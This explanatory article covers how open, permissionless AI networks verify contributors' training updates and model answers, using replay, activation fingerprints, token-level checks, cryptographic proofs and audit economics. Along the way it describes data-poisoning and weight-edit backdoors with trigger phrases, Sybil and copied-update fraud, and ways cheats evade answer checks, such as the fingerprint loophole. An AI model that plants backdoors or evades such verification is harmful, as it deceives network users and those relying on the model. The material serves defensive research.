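# Verifying training updates and checking model answers in open AI networks

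## What strangers contribute to a shared model

An open AI network is a group of computers that anyone may join, without approval, to run or train a shared model. Researchers also call such networks permissionless. The people who join, called contributors, bring hardware that the organisers neither own nor supervise. In return, contributors may get payment, credit or a share in the result.

Strangers in an open AI network contribute either answers from the model or changes to it. If someone asks the network to translate a paragraph, a stranger's computer might run the model and return a hundred-word translation. The person who asked can read it, and a second computer can run the same prompt through the same model and compare the results. A stranger might also train the model for twenty minutes and return a proposed change to it. In Covenant-72B, a language model that strangers trained together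 over the internet and that its organisers presented in March 2026, such a change is a file of about 2 gigabytes that alters more than a billion numbers, and nobody can read it. If the network accepts the change, it becomes part of the model that everyone uses and that all later training builds on.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the sample. A token adds 0.69 to the total before averaging if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if the probability was one tenth, and zero if the model was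 certain of it.

Training lowers a model's loss in small steps. For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so moving every weight slightly against its gradient lowers the loss. In a data centre, many processors share this work and pool their gradients over very fast links after every step. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for this. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes for a model with billions of weights, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second.

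Open networks therefore usually let each contributor train alone for a while. The contributor copies the shared weights, takes a number of local training steps on some text, and reports only the total movement. That report is a pseudo-gradient: the shared weights minus the contributor's weights after the local steps. Aggregation then combines the reports from many contributors into one change:

new weights = old weights − step size × average update

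For example, a single shared weight starts at 0.50, and after local training three contributors have it at 0.47, 0.44 and 0.50. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.03, 0.06 and 0, which average 0.03. With a step size of 1, the new shared weight is 0.47. The real calculation does the same for billions of weights at once.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write the rule in a slightly more general form:

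θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α Σₖ wₖ Δₖ

θ stands for the model's weights, α for the step size, Δₖ for the update from contributor k, and wₖ for the influence that contributor gets. With K contributors and every wₖ equal to 1/K, the formula is the plain average again. Setting wₖ to zero discards contributor k's update. Any judgement about whether to trust a stranger can affect the model only by changing wₖ or by altering Δₖ before the sum.

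### One round of Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights, also called parameters, and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model in rounds. In each round, a contributor took 30 local steps, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so a single update came from training on nearly 12 million tokens.

An uncompressed update would hold one number for each weight and take up 288 gigabytes in ordinary 32-bit form. The contributor's software reduces this to about 2 gigabytes by dividing the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeping only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change it keeps takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction by a factor of a little over 146.

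The software stores the other changes on the contributor's machine, shrinks them slightly, and adds them to the next round's changes before it again picks the largest. This method loses little information, but it makes each update depend on leftovers from earlier rounds that nobody else holds, as well as on the current round's training.

Contributors upload their updates to cloud storage that all the others can read. A validator, the party that checks contributions and decides which ones to accept or pay, then selects at most 20 updates. It uses a scoring system called Gauntlet, which scores each update mainly by how much it lowers the loss. Every contributor downloads the selected updates and computes the same average, so all copies of the model stay identical without a central machine to do the averaging.

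On average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The organisers deliberately kept a surplus of contributors so that a newcomer could quickly replace anyone who dropped out, so the gap should not be read as the number of cheats. Over the whole run, at least 70 different identifiers on the Bittensor blockchain, which coordinated the work and the payments, contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because an identifier can change owners. But one party can also hold several identifiers, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent parties.

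Anyone could join the run in principle, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are data-centre chips. *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter issue written from outside the project, puts the number of participants at about 20 and calls the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The model does well against earlier models of its size. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%.

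### Approved contributors and open doors

Earlier runs over the internet were more selective. Lidin and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, as runs that took updates only from contributors on an approved list. *Is this the future of AI?*, in Tom's Guide, described an early run by Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, in which outsiders could take part only by renting chips that the company had selected, through its platform. An approved list replaces much of the verification, because the organiser knows who sent each update, can expel contributors, and need not worry much that ten contributors are really one.

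0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, objected to the attention that Covenant-72B received, pointing to a 107-billion-parameter model it had trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. This dispute over records concerns model size, which has little bearing on whether a network can trust people it does not know.

Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, was trained on 500 billion tokens in an open run between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Over the run, 330 machines contributed, with a limit of 60 at any one time. Most had consumer graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 distinct clients that asked to join and 208 that got in. Most refusals happened because the run was full.

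No contributor to Pluralis-8B held the whole model. The organisers split its layers into seven consecutive stages and gave each outside machine a copy of one of the five middle stages. For every passage of text, the machine runs intermediate results from the previous stage through its own layers and sends the output to the next stage. It later does the same with gradients in the reverse direction. It also trains its copy of the stage, and every 20 steps it sends 5% of the stage's weights for averaging with the other copies. A stranger therefore contributes a stream of intermediate results and pieces of the weights themselves, whereas contributors to Covenant-72B sent one pseudo-gradient per round.

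Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages and did all the averaging. Its central gatekeeper tested each applicant's hardware and connection and checked that the machine was running an unmodified copy of the official software. The software check matters because each machine reports how many samples it has processed, and that report determines its influence on the average. Altered software could report samples it had never processed. Anyone could apply to this run, but the organisers say it was not decentralised.

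Open runs also differ in how much training a stranger does before anyone checks the result. In dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, a competition to train a model of 10 billion parameters between 2 June and 10 August 2026, contributors trained complete rival versions of the current best model. A rival replaced that model only if the reduction in loss was statistically solid. Of 2,163 such duels, 203 produced a new best model. The competition ran on the same part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. Covenant AI had by then left the network, and its founder had accused a Bittensor co-founder of asserting personal control over the project, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported. A few people can still control a network's rules even if anyone can contribute to it.

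### Private data, public data and adapters

All of these are cases of open pretraining, in which strangers build a general model from public text and the organisers usually decide who trains on which part. Covenant-72B's contributors downloaded prepared portions of a public web collection. A validator can fetch the same text, so it can at least check whether an update fits the data the contributor was supposed to use.

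Federated learning removes that possibility by design. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the boundaries between organisations, with each owner keeping its data at home and sending only model updates. Several hospitals might improve a shared model this way without showing one another their patient records. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) aims at federated development of large models across countries, with local control. The owners' data usually differ, so honest updates differ too. For example, a hospital that treats rare diseases will send an unusual update because its patients are unusual. Gauntlet's designers could assume that all honest contributors draw on the same kind of text and that their updates should have similar sizes, but that assumption may well be false in a federated project.

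In a third arrangement, contributors exchange adapters, which are small add-ons that change a finished model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the product of two small matrices added to a large frozen one. A full update to a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million numbers, while two matrices of 8,192 by 16 have about 262,000 between them. On *Bittensor Subnet 47*, for example, contributors refine an existing 4-billion-parameter model with adapters of limited size. An adapter is quick to send and try out, but its numbers are no easier to read than those of a full update. The arrangements also overlap, as institutions in a federated project often exchange LoRA adapters because the files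 are small.

### Who might send a bad update

When a network pays for updates, some people will want to be paid without doing the work. These free riders would be happy for training to succeed through other people's work, and they have no wish to damage the model. Gauntlet's first live run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, paid contributors in tokens with real monetary value. Lidin and colleagues list two ways to collect this money dishonestly. A contributor can copy an update someone else has uploaded and submit it before the round closes, or can register several times and send the same update under each name.

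In a Sybil attack, one party registers several times to pose as many contributors. Besides enabling fraud, this gives the party more influence over the shared model. If a round accepts 20 updates and gives them equal influence, a party behind five of them controls a quarter of the average. Expensive hardware requirements make this harder, but only if each identity has to do its own computing.

Vandals want the training to fail. A vandal might be a competitor, someone with a grudge, or someone who has bet against the network's token. They submit poisoned updates, which are updates made to damage the shared model or to plant behaviour that its other users do not want. If the network takes a plain average of the updates, a single vandal can change the model drastically. If a fourth contributor joins the earlier example and reports a pseudo-gradient of 3.00 for the weight that stood at 0.50,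 the average jumps from 0.03 to 0.77 and the new weight is −0.27, far from where any of the honest contributors had put it. Covenant-72B rescaled the updates before averaging them so that no single one could dominate through size alone. The danger is greatest when a contributor first joins, since it can do the harm in one round, before its score has had time to fall.

Harmful updates can come from attackers, but also from faulty graphics cards, outdated copies of the model or overambitious attempts to earn more. Computer scientists use "Byzantine" for participants who depart from the agreed procedure for any reason, and a defence has to cope with all of them without knowing their motives.

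An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the training to succeed, because the backdoor is useless if nobody uses the model. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, the model might write code with a security hole when a request contains an odd phrase, but work normally on other requests.

Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. If testers put the trigger into 200 prompts and get the insecure code 180 times, the rate is 90%. Testers must know the trigger to run this test, and the loss on ordinary text may not show that one exists. A free rider's copied update can also lower the loss, while a vandal's crude update will normally raise it.

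## How a single model answer is checked

A validator can check whether an answer is correct or whether the agreed model produced it, and the two checks can give different results. If the agreed model gets a sum wrong, a contributor who ran it faithfully has still done the job. A contributor who secretly runs a much smaller model has cheated even if that model gets the sum right, because the network promised its user a particular model.

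### Checking that an answer is correct

Correctness is easy to check if the validator already knows the answer. It can prepare problems with solutions, mix them in with ordinary requests and compare what comes back. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market for answers from strangers' computers that uses such tests when a contributor first joins. Passing shows that the contributor's machine can run the model, but not that it will keep running it.

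Unit tests do a similar job for computer code. A unit test runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. If a prompt asks for a function that sorts lists, the validator can try the function on twenty lists in a fraction of a second, regardless of who or what wrote it. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a function that passes all twenty may still fail on an empty list.

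Proof checkers give a stronger guarantee, because a proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Lean (2026) lists four separately written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so that a bug in one shows up as a disagreement with the others. A proof can be much harder to find than to check. SiliconANGLE describes how several dozen AI agents at Anthropic spent 11 days and 6 billion tokens writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Checking the proof doesn't require trusting the agents or knowing which model they ran, but someone does have to read the formal statement of the theorem and confirm that it matches what the mathematicians meant.

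For most requests to a language model, such as a condolence letter or advice about a job offer, no program can establish that the answer is good. A second model or a panel of people can grade the answer, but graders disagree and may reward fluent writing. So for open-ended prose and advice, a network can do little more than check that the agreed model wrote the answer.

### Replay, and why honest machines disagree

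*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a contributor can save money on an answer, including using a smaller model, shortening the context, reusing a cached reply to a similar request, and quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Someone reading a single answer will rarely notice any of these.

The obvious way to check an answer is replay, in which the validator runs the same prompt through the same model and compares the two answers. The validator needs the model's weights, the full prompt, the settings and any random seed. Open networks normally publish the weights, whereas customers of closed commercial models don't have them, as Song points out.

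Two machines can correctly run the same model on the same prompt and still return different text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can affect its total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds thousands of terms at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests it is handling.

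These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the text a language model produces. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, the simplest rule, it picks the token with the highest score. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the two machines then produce different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses this behaviour in commercial services. In one of the company's tests, cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different outputs. Models that reason at length before answering are especially prone to this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference in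 the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of thought and lower the model's accuracy.

Engineers can remove much of this variation if they control the machines. If both runs use the same chip, the same software and arithmetic routines that are unaffected by batch size, the replay matches exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that ordinary inference software is already reproducible without slower settings, provided the auditor has the right information about the original run. Lin and Zhang sent 16 greedy requests to BeeNet, a live network of the kind they propose, and the outputs from each of the two models they tried were identical word for word. However, all of those requests went to machines labelled as having the same graphics card, and a network that anyone can join will have many kinds.

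A validator can at least keep one swapped token from affecting the rest of the comparison by running the prompt and the contributor's finished answer through the model as a single text, instead of generating its own answer. At each position, it calculates what should come next given the contributor's own words up to that point. This is also faster, because a model can read tokens in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times.

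### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks activations, the numbers inside the model as it reads or writes. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations for every token. The method relies on rounding leaving large activations almost unchanged, though activations near zero may be far off.

As the contributor's machine generates an answer, its software picks out the 128 largest activations in the last layer every 32 tokens. It then finds a polynomial that maps the position of each of these activations to its value. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. Together with one more 2-byte number needed for the arithmetic, they make a fingerprint of 258 bytes. Sending all the activations for the same 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

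The validator runs the answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and uses the polynomial to recover the contributor's values at those positions. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. For the values whose exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, and rejects the answer if the mean difference is more than 10 units or the median difference is more than 8.

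Ong and colleagues tested this on different graphics cards and with different versions of the attention software. The worst honest run had 28 mismatched exponents. When they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even a short one telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents were mismatched. Answers from a different model had at least 125 mismatches. TOPLOC therefore accepted every honest answer and rejected every dishonest one. The researchers chose the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. On a 13-billion-parameter model, validation took 81 milliseconds, and creating the fingerprint took the contributor about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

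Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between answers computed with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and they expect slight prompt edits and light retraining to be hard to detect too. *TensorCommitments* (2026) questions whether checking the last layer is enough, and instead audits selected layers throughout the model.

TOPLOC also has a loophole that adjusting the thresholds cannot close. A contributor can write the answer with a cheap model, run the finished text once through the agreed model, and send the fingerprint from that pass. The fingerprint will be perfect. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, it proves that the agreed model would have those activations when given that text, but it does not show where the text came from. The contributor could also attach a valid fingerprint to an advertisement written by hand. Using a cheap model still saves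 some money, because the single pass through the agreed model runs in the fast parallel mode.

### Comparing tokens while allowing for noise

Closing the loophole requires checking how the contributor chose each token. This is difficult because most services choose tokens partly at random to make answers less repetitive. DiFR addresses this by having the contributor and the checker use the same random numbers.

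A common way to choose at random is to add some noise to every logit and take the token with the highest total:

total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit, gᵢ is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the model is. If the contributor and the validator start from the same seed, they generate exactly the same noise. Any disagreement between them must then come from the logits. The validator measures it as a gap:

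δ = highest total − total of the contributor's token

Suppose the validator calculates a total of 5.30 for "river" and 5.29 for "stream", and the contributor's answer has "stream". The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the answer has "money" instead, with a total of 2.10, the gap is 3.20, which an honest run is very unlikely to produce. The validator caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold learned from trusted machines. A contributor who writes an advertisement by hand will now fail, because the shared seed leaves almost no choice about the next word. Over 98% of tokens from honest machines matched the validator's exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

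A cheat's tokens also mostly match. Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95% of tokens agree when the set-up differed slightly from the agreed one, so a validator has to collect evidence over a long stretch of text. They tested three models on about a million tokens for each set-up, scoring how well DiFR separated honest from dishonest batches while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the honest ones. DiFR needed 300 tokens for near-perfect detection of a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits. Compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, to 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect, which is longer than many answers.

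In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the contributor sends compressed activations along with the text. This method detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens, and used 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But it has the same loophole as TOPLOC because it checks the activations but not how the contributor chose the words.

Checking an answer also requires deciding which machines count as honest. One of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave noticeably different results under a second, legitimate software package. The differences were about as large as those from the 8-bit memory compression, so Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main honest group. Even then, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the group included two types of graphics card, though it could when the validator and contributor had matching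 equipment.

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested DiFR on a harder case, in which an attacker builds a model that behaves well at full precision but turns malicious when compressed to 4 bits. Using a full-precision reference, DiFR flagged honest 4-bit copies as adversarial too. It correctly detected that they differed from the reference, but could not tell whether the difference was harmful.

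### Proofs that need no replay

Any form of replay requires the validator to have its own copy of the model. Cryptographic proofs remove this requirement. The contributor first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights so that it cannot swap them later. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

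For years, proving that a model had computed an answer correctly was too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token of a 2,000-token answer needed its own pass, proving the answer would take more than 18 days.

FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, is far faster than an earlier system called VerInf. Both have been used on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its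 provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is just under 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published figures for other systems and finds proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of roughly ten to a thousand times.

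*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole answers from models of around 30 billion parameters, including the random choice of each token and the decision to stop, whereas FlashProve's default proof covers a single token. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. As a rough comparison, BeeNet's published price for that many output tokens is about 0.03 cents, although its models may well be smaller. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, but this hardly matters for a model whose weights are already public.

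A more awkward limitation of both systems is that a proof has to be about exact whole-number arithmetic, so it covers an integer version of the model, while ordinary software runs the floating-point original. Solberg reports that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same greedy token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the original at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. Even at those lower rates, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from conventional software matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. A network can avoid the mismatch by agreeing to serve the integer version. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's integer versions scored less than two percentage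 points below the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Some schemes need less computation because they prove only a sample of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the contributor commits to every intermediate value in the calculation and then reveals the ones along a randomly chosen path. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same 7-billion-parameter model. However, the validator has to assume that different models produce distinguishable values along such paths. Song's system samples blocks of the original floating-point calculation, so it doesn't need an integer version. If a share σ of the work is bad and the validator samples k blocks, it catches the contributor with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. At the default settings,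 however, a contributor can skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires a full proof, but only for randomly chosen requests.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Checking only some answers can be enough if contributors have something to lose. Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market holds each payment for a number of days, and a contributor caught cheating in that time forfeits everything on hold.

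The contributor must not know in advance which answers the validator will audit, so it delivers the answer and signs a receipt before the market publishes a random number. The random number and the receipt together determine whether the answer is audited. Anyone can repeat that calculation, so the operator can't secretly exempt contributors it favors.

Cheating does not pay on average if

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

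where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit detects the cheating, B is any deposit the contributor has put down, E is its earnings on hold, and g is what it gains by cheating once. Lin and Zhang assume that g is at most the price of the job. If honest work is profitable at all, the cost that a cheat avoids must be less than the payment.

A contributor who does 2,000 jobs a day at one cent each, with payments held for seven days and no deposit, has 14,000 payments on hold, worth $140. If an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, auditing one job in 12,600 is just enough to offset the payment for a faked job, because the expected loss from a single cheat is then $140 × 0.9 ÷ 12,600, or one cent. Lin and Zhang add a safety factor of two, which raises the audit rate to one job in 6,300, or about 0.32 replays a day.

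A contributor who does ten times as many jobs also has ten times as much on hold, so the market can audit one-tenth the share of those jobs. The number of replays per contributor stays at 0.32 a day, or about one every three days. This rate is the safety factor divided by the product of the detection rate and the window in days, or 2 ÷ (0.9 × 7).

Newcomers have no earnings on hold, so the market always audits their first job and then audits less often. This requires a deposit of only about a ninth of one payment, plus about 21 replays before a contributor doing 2,000 jobs a day has a full week of earnings on hold. It also removes the incentive for a Sybil attack, since every extra identity starts with no held earnings and faces the same intensive auditing.

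Audits also make mistakes, and an honest contributor flagged by mistake loses everything on hold. Let f be the chance that an audit wrongly flags an honest job. At the lowest audit rate that still deters cheating, the honest contributor loses a share f/d of its income in the long run. If it will put up with losing a share ε, and a cheat gains at most the price of the job, the market can work only when

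f/d ≤ ε

With ε at 1% and d at 0.9, the false-flag rate has to be 0.9% or lower. At a false-flag rate of 1%, no audit rate both deters cheats and keeps honest contributors in the market. Holding payments for longer doesn't help, because it raises an honest contributor's losses as much as a cheat's. The 0.9% limit also leaves out the safety factor, which doubles the audits and therefore the false alarms. With the safety factor included, the market that needs 0.32 replays a day requires a false-flag rate of 0.45% or lower.

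That target is demanding for the available methods. Lin and Zhang measured neither the detection rate nor the false-flag rate of any audit. Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR at a false-flag rate of 1%, which is already too high, and even at that rate it needed thousands of tokens to detect the subtler cheats. An audit of one short answer would catch far fewer than 90% of such cheats. The validator could combine several answers from the same contributor, which would require more replays, or it could leave doubtful cases undecided and allow appeals, as Lin and Zhang suggest.

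The calculations also assume that contributors care only about the price of the job. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that someone might make more by reselling users' prompts. The model also leaves out an attacker willing to lose $140 to insert a security hole into one company's code. With one job in 6,300 audited, a single attempt would almost certainly go undetected.

### Where the ease comes from

It is easy to check whether a Lean proof or code with good tests is correct, but harder to check an answer's provenance, meaning which model produced it. Anyone can verify the enormous amount of calculation Bitcoin's miners do with a single step. Lin and Zhang stress that model answers have no such shortcut, and that checking one takes about as much computation as producing it. Reading the answer in parallel reduces the work threefold to fivefold, which is far less than the reduction in Bitcoin. A cryptographic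 proof is easy to check only because the contributor has done dozens of times the original work to produce it.

The validator can compare an answer with the correct output. Once the network has fixed the weights, prompt, settings and seed, any machine with the model can compute that output, give or take some rounding. Answers are also short enough for the validator to examine every token. Since most cheats save money by doing the same thing on every request, the validator can learn a good deal about the rest from a few answers.

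A bad answer is also easy to discard. The validator deletes it and sends the prompt to someone else, and the model doesn't change. This works best when the customer isn't in a hurry. Lin and Zhang expect their market to begin with jobs such as labelling data and translating documents in bulk, where a customer could wait for the audits before relying on the results. An audit the next day doesn't help someone who asks for medical advice and acts on it that evening.

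## What it would mean to verify an update

Replaying a model's computation is enough to check most of what a customer wants to know about its answer. Verifying a training update requires separate checks of how the contributor computed it, which data they used and how it will affect the model, because an update can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

### Process, data and effect

An update is the result of a calculation:

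Δ = F(θ, s, D, r)

F is the agreed training procedure and θ the shared weights at the start of the round. D is the training data in order, r the settings and random seeds, and s anything the contributor's machine has kept from earlier rounds.

A process check tests whether F produces Δ from the declared inputs, apart from rounding. A data check tests whether D obeys the network's rules. For example, a network might require contributors to train on an assigned portion of text, let them add more from an approved collection, and forbid planted documents. An effect check tests how the model behaves once the network has applied Δ. It can be run without knowing F or D, but someone has to decide which behaviour to test.

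A data check involves finding out what D was and then judging it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) formally define the first task, which they call proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A trainer who names the true dataset must pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and one who names a different dataset for the same weights must fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever forgery they can feasibly compute. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

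Choi and colleagues don't claim to have a method that provably meets this definition. They accept that any check that takes much less computation than repeating the training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few places. One contributor's round in Covenant-72B uses 5,760 passages. If the contributor swaps one and the validator examines 100 at random, the validator has a 1.7% chance of finding the swap.

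*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines the process check with this first part of the data check. The software records a fingerprint of the weights and of the data at every training step, and it replays a random selection of steps. A validator can then find out whether a particular document was in the training data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the recording slowed training by at most 19%. Someone still has to judge the quality of the documents.

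### Four contributors

Imagine that Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave all contribute to the same round.

Suppose Alice runs the official software unaltered but has added poisoned documents to her data. She passes the process check but fails the data check. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

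Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 3.6% of what one Covenant-72B contributor processes in a round. Alice could fit them all into a single update, but that might not be enough for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues spread their documents throughout training and did not test a 72-billion-parameter model. In a related experiment, they found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into each batch. The network would also average Alice's update with those of other contributors.

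Bob trains on his assigned portion and then on more text from the approved collection. He fails the process check because the recipe fixes how much text to use, but his data are fine and the extra training improves his update. When Lidin and colleagues simulated Gauntlet, a contributor who trained on 800,000 tokens a round clearly outscored one who used the standard 400,000. They wanted to reward such improvements, but a check by exact recomputation would reject them.

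Carol downloads a neighbour's update before the round closes and submits it as her own. The update was computed by the agreed procedure, so it passes a process check unless the procedure also specifies who must do the computing. It fails the data check because it was computed from the neighbour's portion of text. Gauntlet tests for this by comparing how much an update helps on the contributor's assigned text and on other text. Carol's update lowers the loss as much as the original does, but a network that accepts both counts the same work twice.

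Dave trains honestly on his assigned portion and then adds a small change to the weights that plants a trigger. His data are fine and his update lowers the average loss, but he hasn't followed the procedure. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger by adding changes to the weights during training, with almost no effect on the loss.

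| Contributor | Process check | Data check | Effect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: right code, poisoned data | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the test includes the trigger |
| Bob: extra good data | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Carol: copied update | Pass | Fail | Pass, when tested alone |
| Dave: lower loss, hidden trigger | Fail | Pass | Pass on average loss, fail on the trigger |

An update can have a correct process, acceptable data or a good effect, and none of these guarantees either of the others. Alice's update has a correct process but lacks acceptable data and a good effect. Dave's has acceptable data but lacks the other two. Bob's has a good effect without a correct process, and Carol's has a good effect without acceptable data.

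Passing both the process and data checks does not guarantee that an update has a good effect. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a model. A proof that the company ran the promised computation would not reveal that its data were skewed. Even with good data, training sometimes produces a poor model.

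### Why updates are harder to check than answers

The case that updates are harder to check rests on five premises, some of them stronger than others.

First, a validator often has no reference update for comparison. Hospitals in a federated project keep their records private, so nobody else can repeat their training. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), contributors exchange adapters directly, see only the ones their neighbours send, and have no clean model to compare them against. Gauntlet's contributors may vary the training recipe, so there is no single correct update.

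Even with public data and a fixed recipe, a validator needs s, the state left over from earlier rounds. In Covenant-72B, this includes the changes that compression held back and the memory of the training algorithm, AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes contributors keeping such memory between rounds in DiLoCo, an earlier method in which they also train alone between exchanges. In Covenant-72B, the held-back changes and the two averages add up to three numbers for each of 72 billion weights, or 864 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. Sending this state at the upload speed of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed would take more than 17 hours, while the training itself takes 20 minutes.

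These obstacles come from choices about how to run the network. Organisers could fix the recipe, use only public data and have contributors clear their machines' memory at the start of every round. The right update would then be as well defined as the right answer to a prompt, apart from rounding differences. But the network would lose Bob's improvements and all private data, and clearing the memory might slow the training. So the premise holds for projects that use private data or let contributors change the recipe, but not for updates in general.

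The second premise is that an update affects the model's answers to inputs nobody has tested. A validator can examine every token of an answer, but it cannot test the updated model on every prompt. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so there are more than 10¹⁰⁸ possible 20-token prompts.

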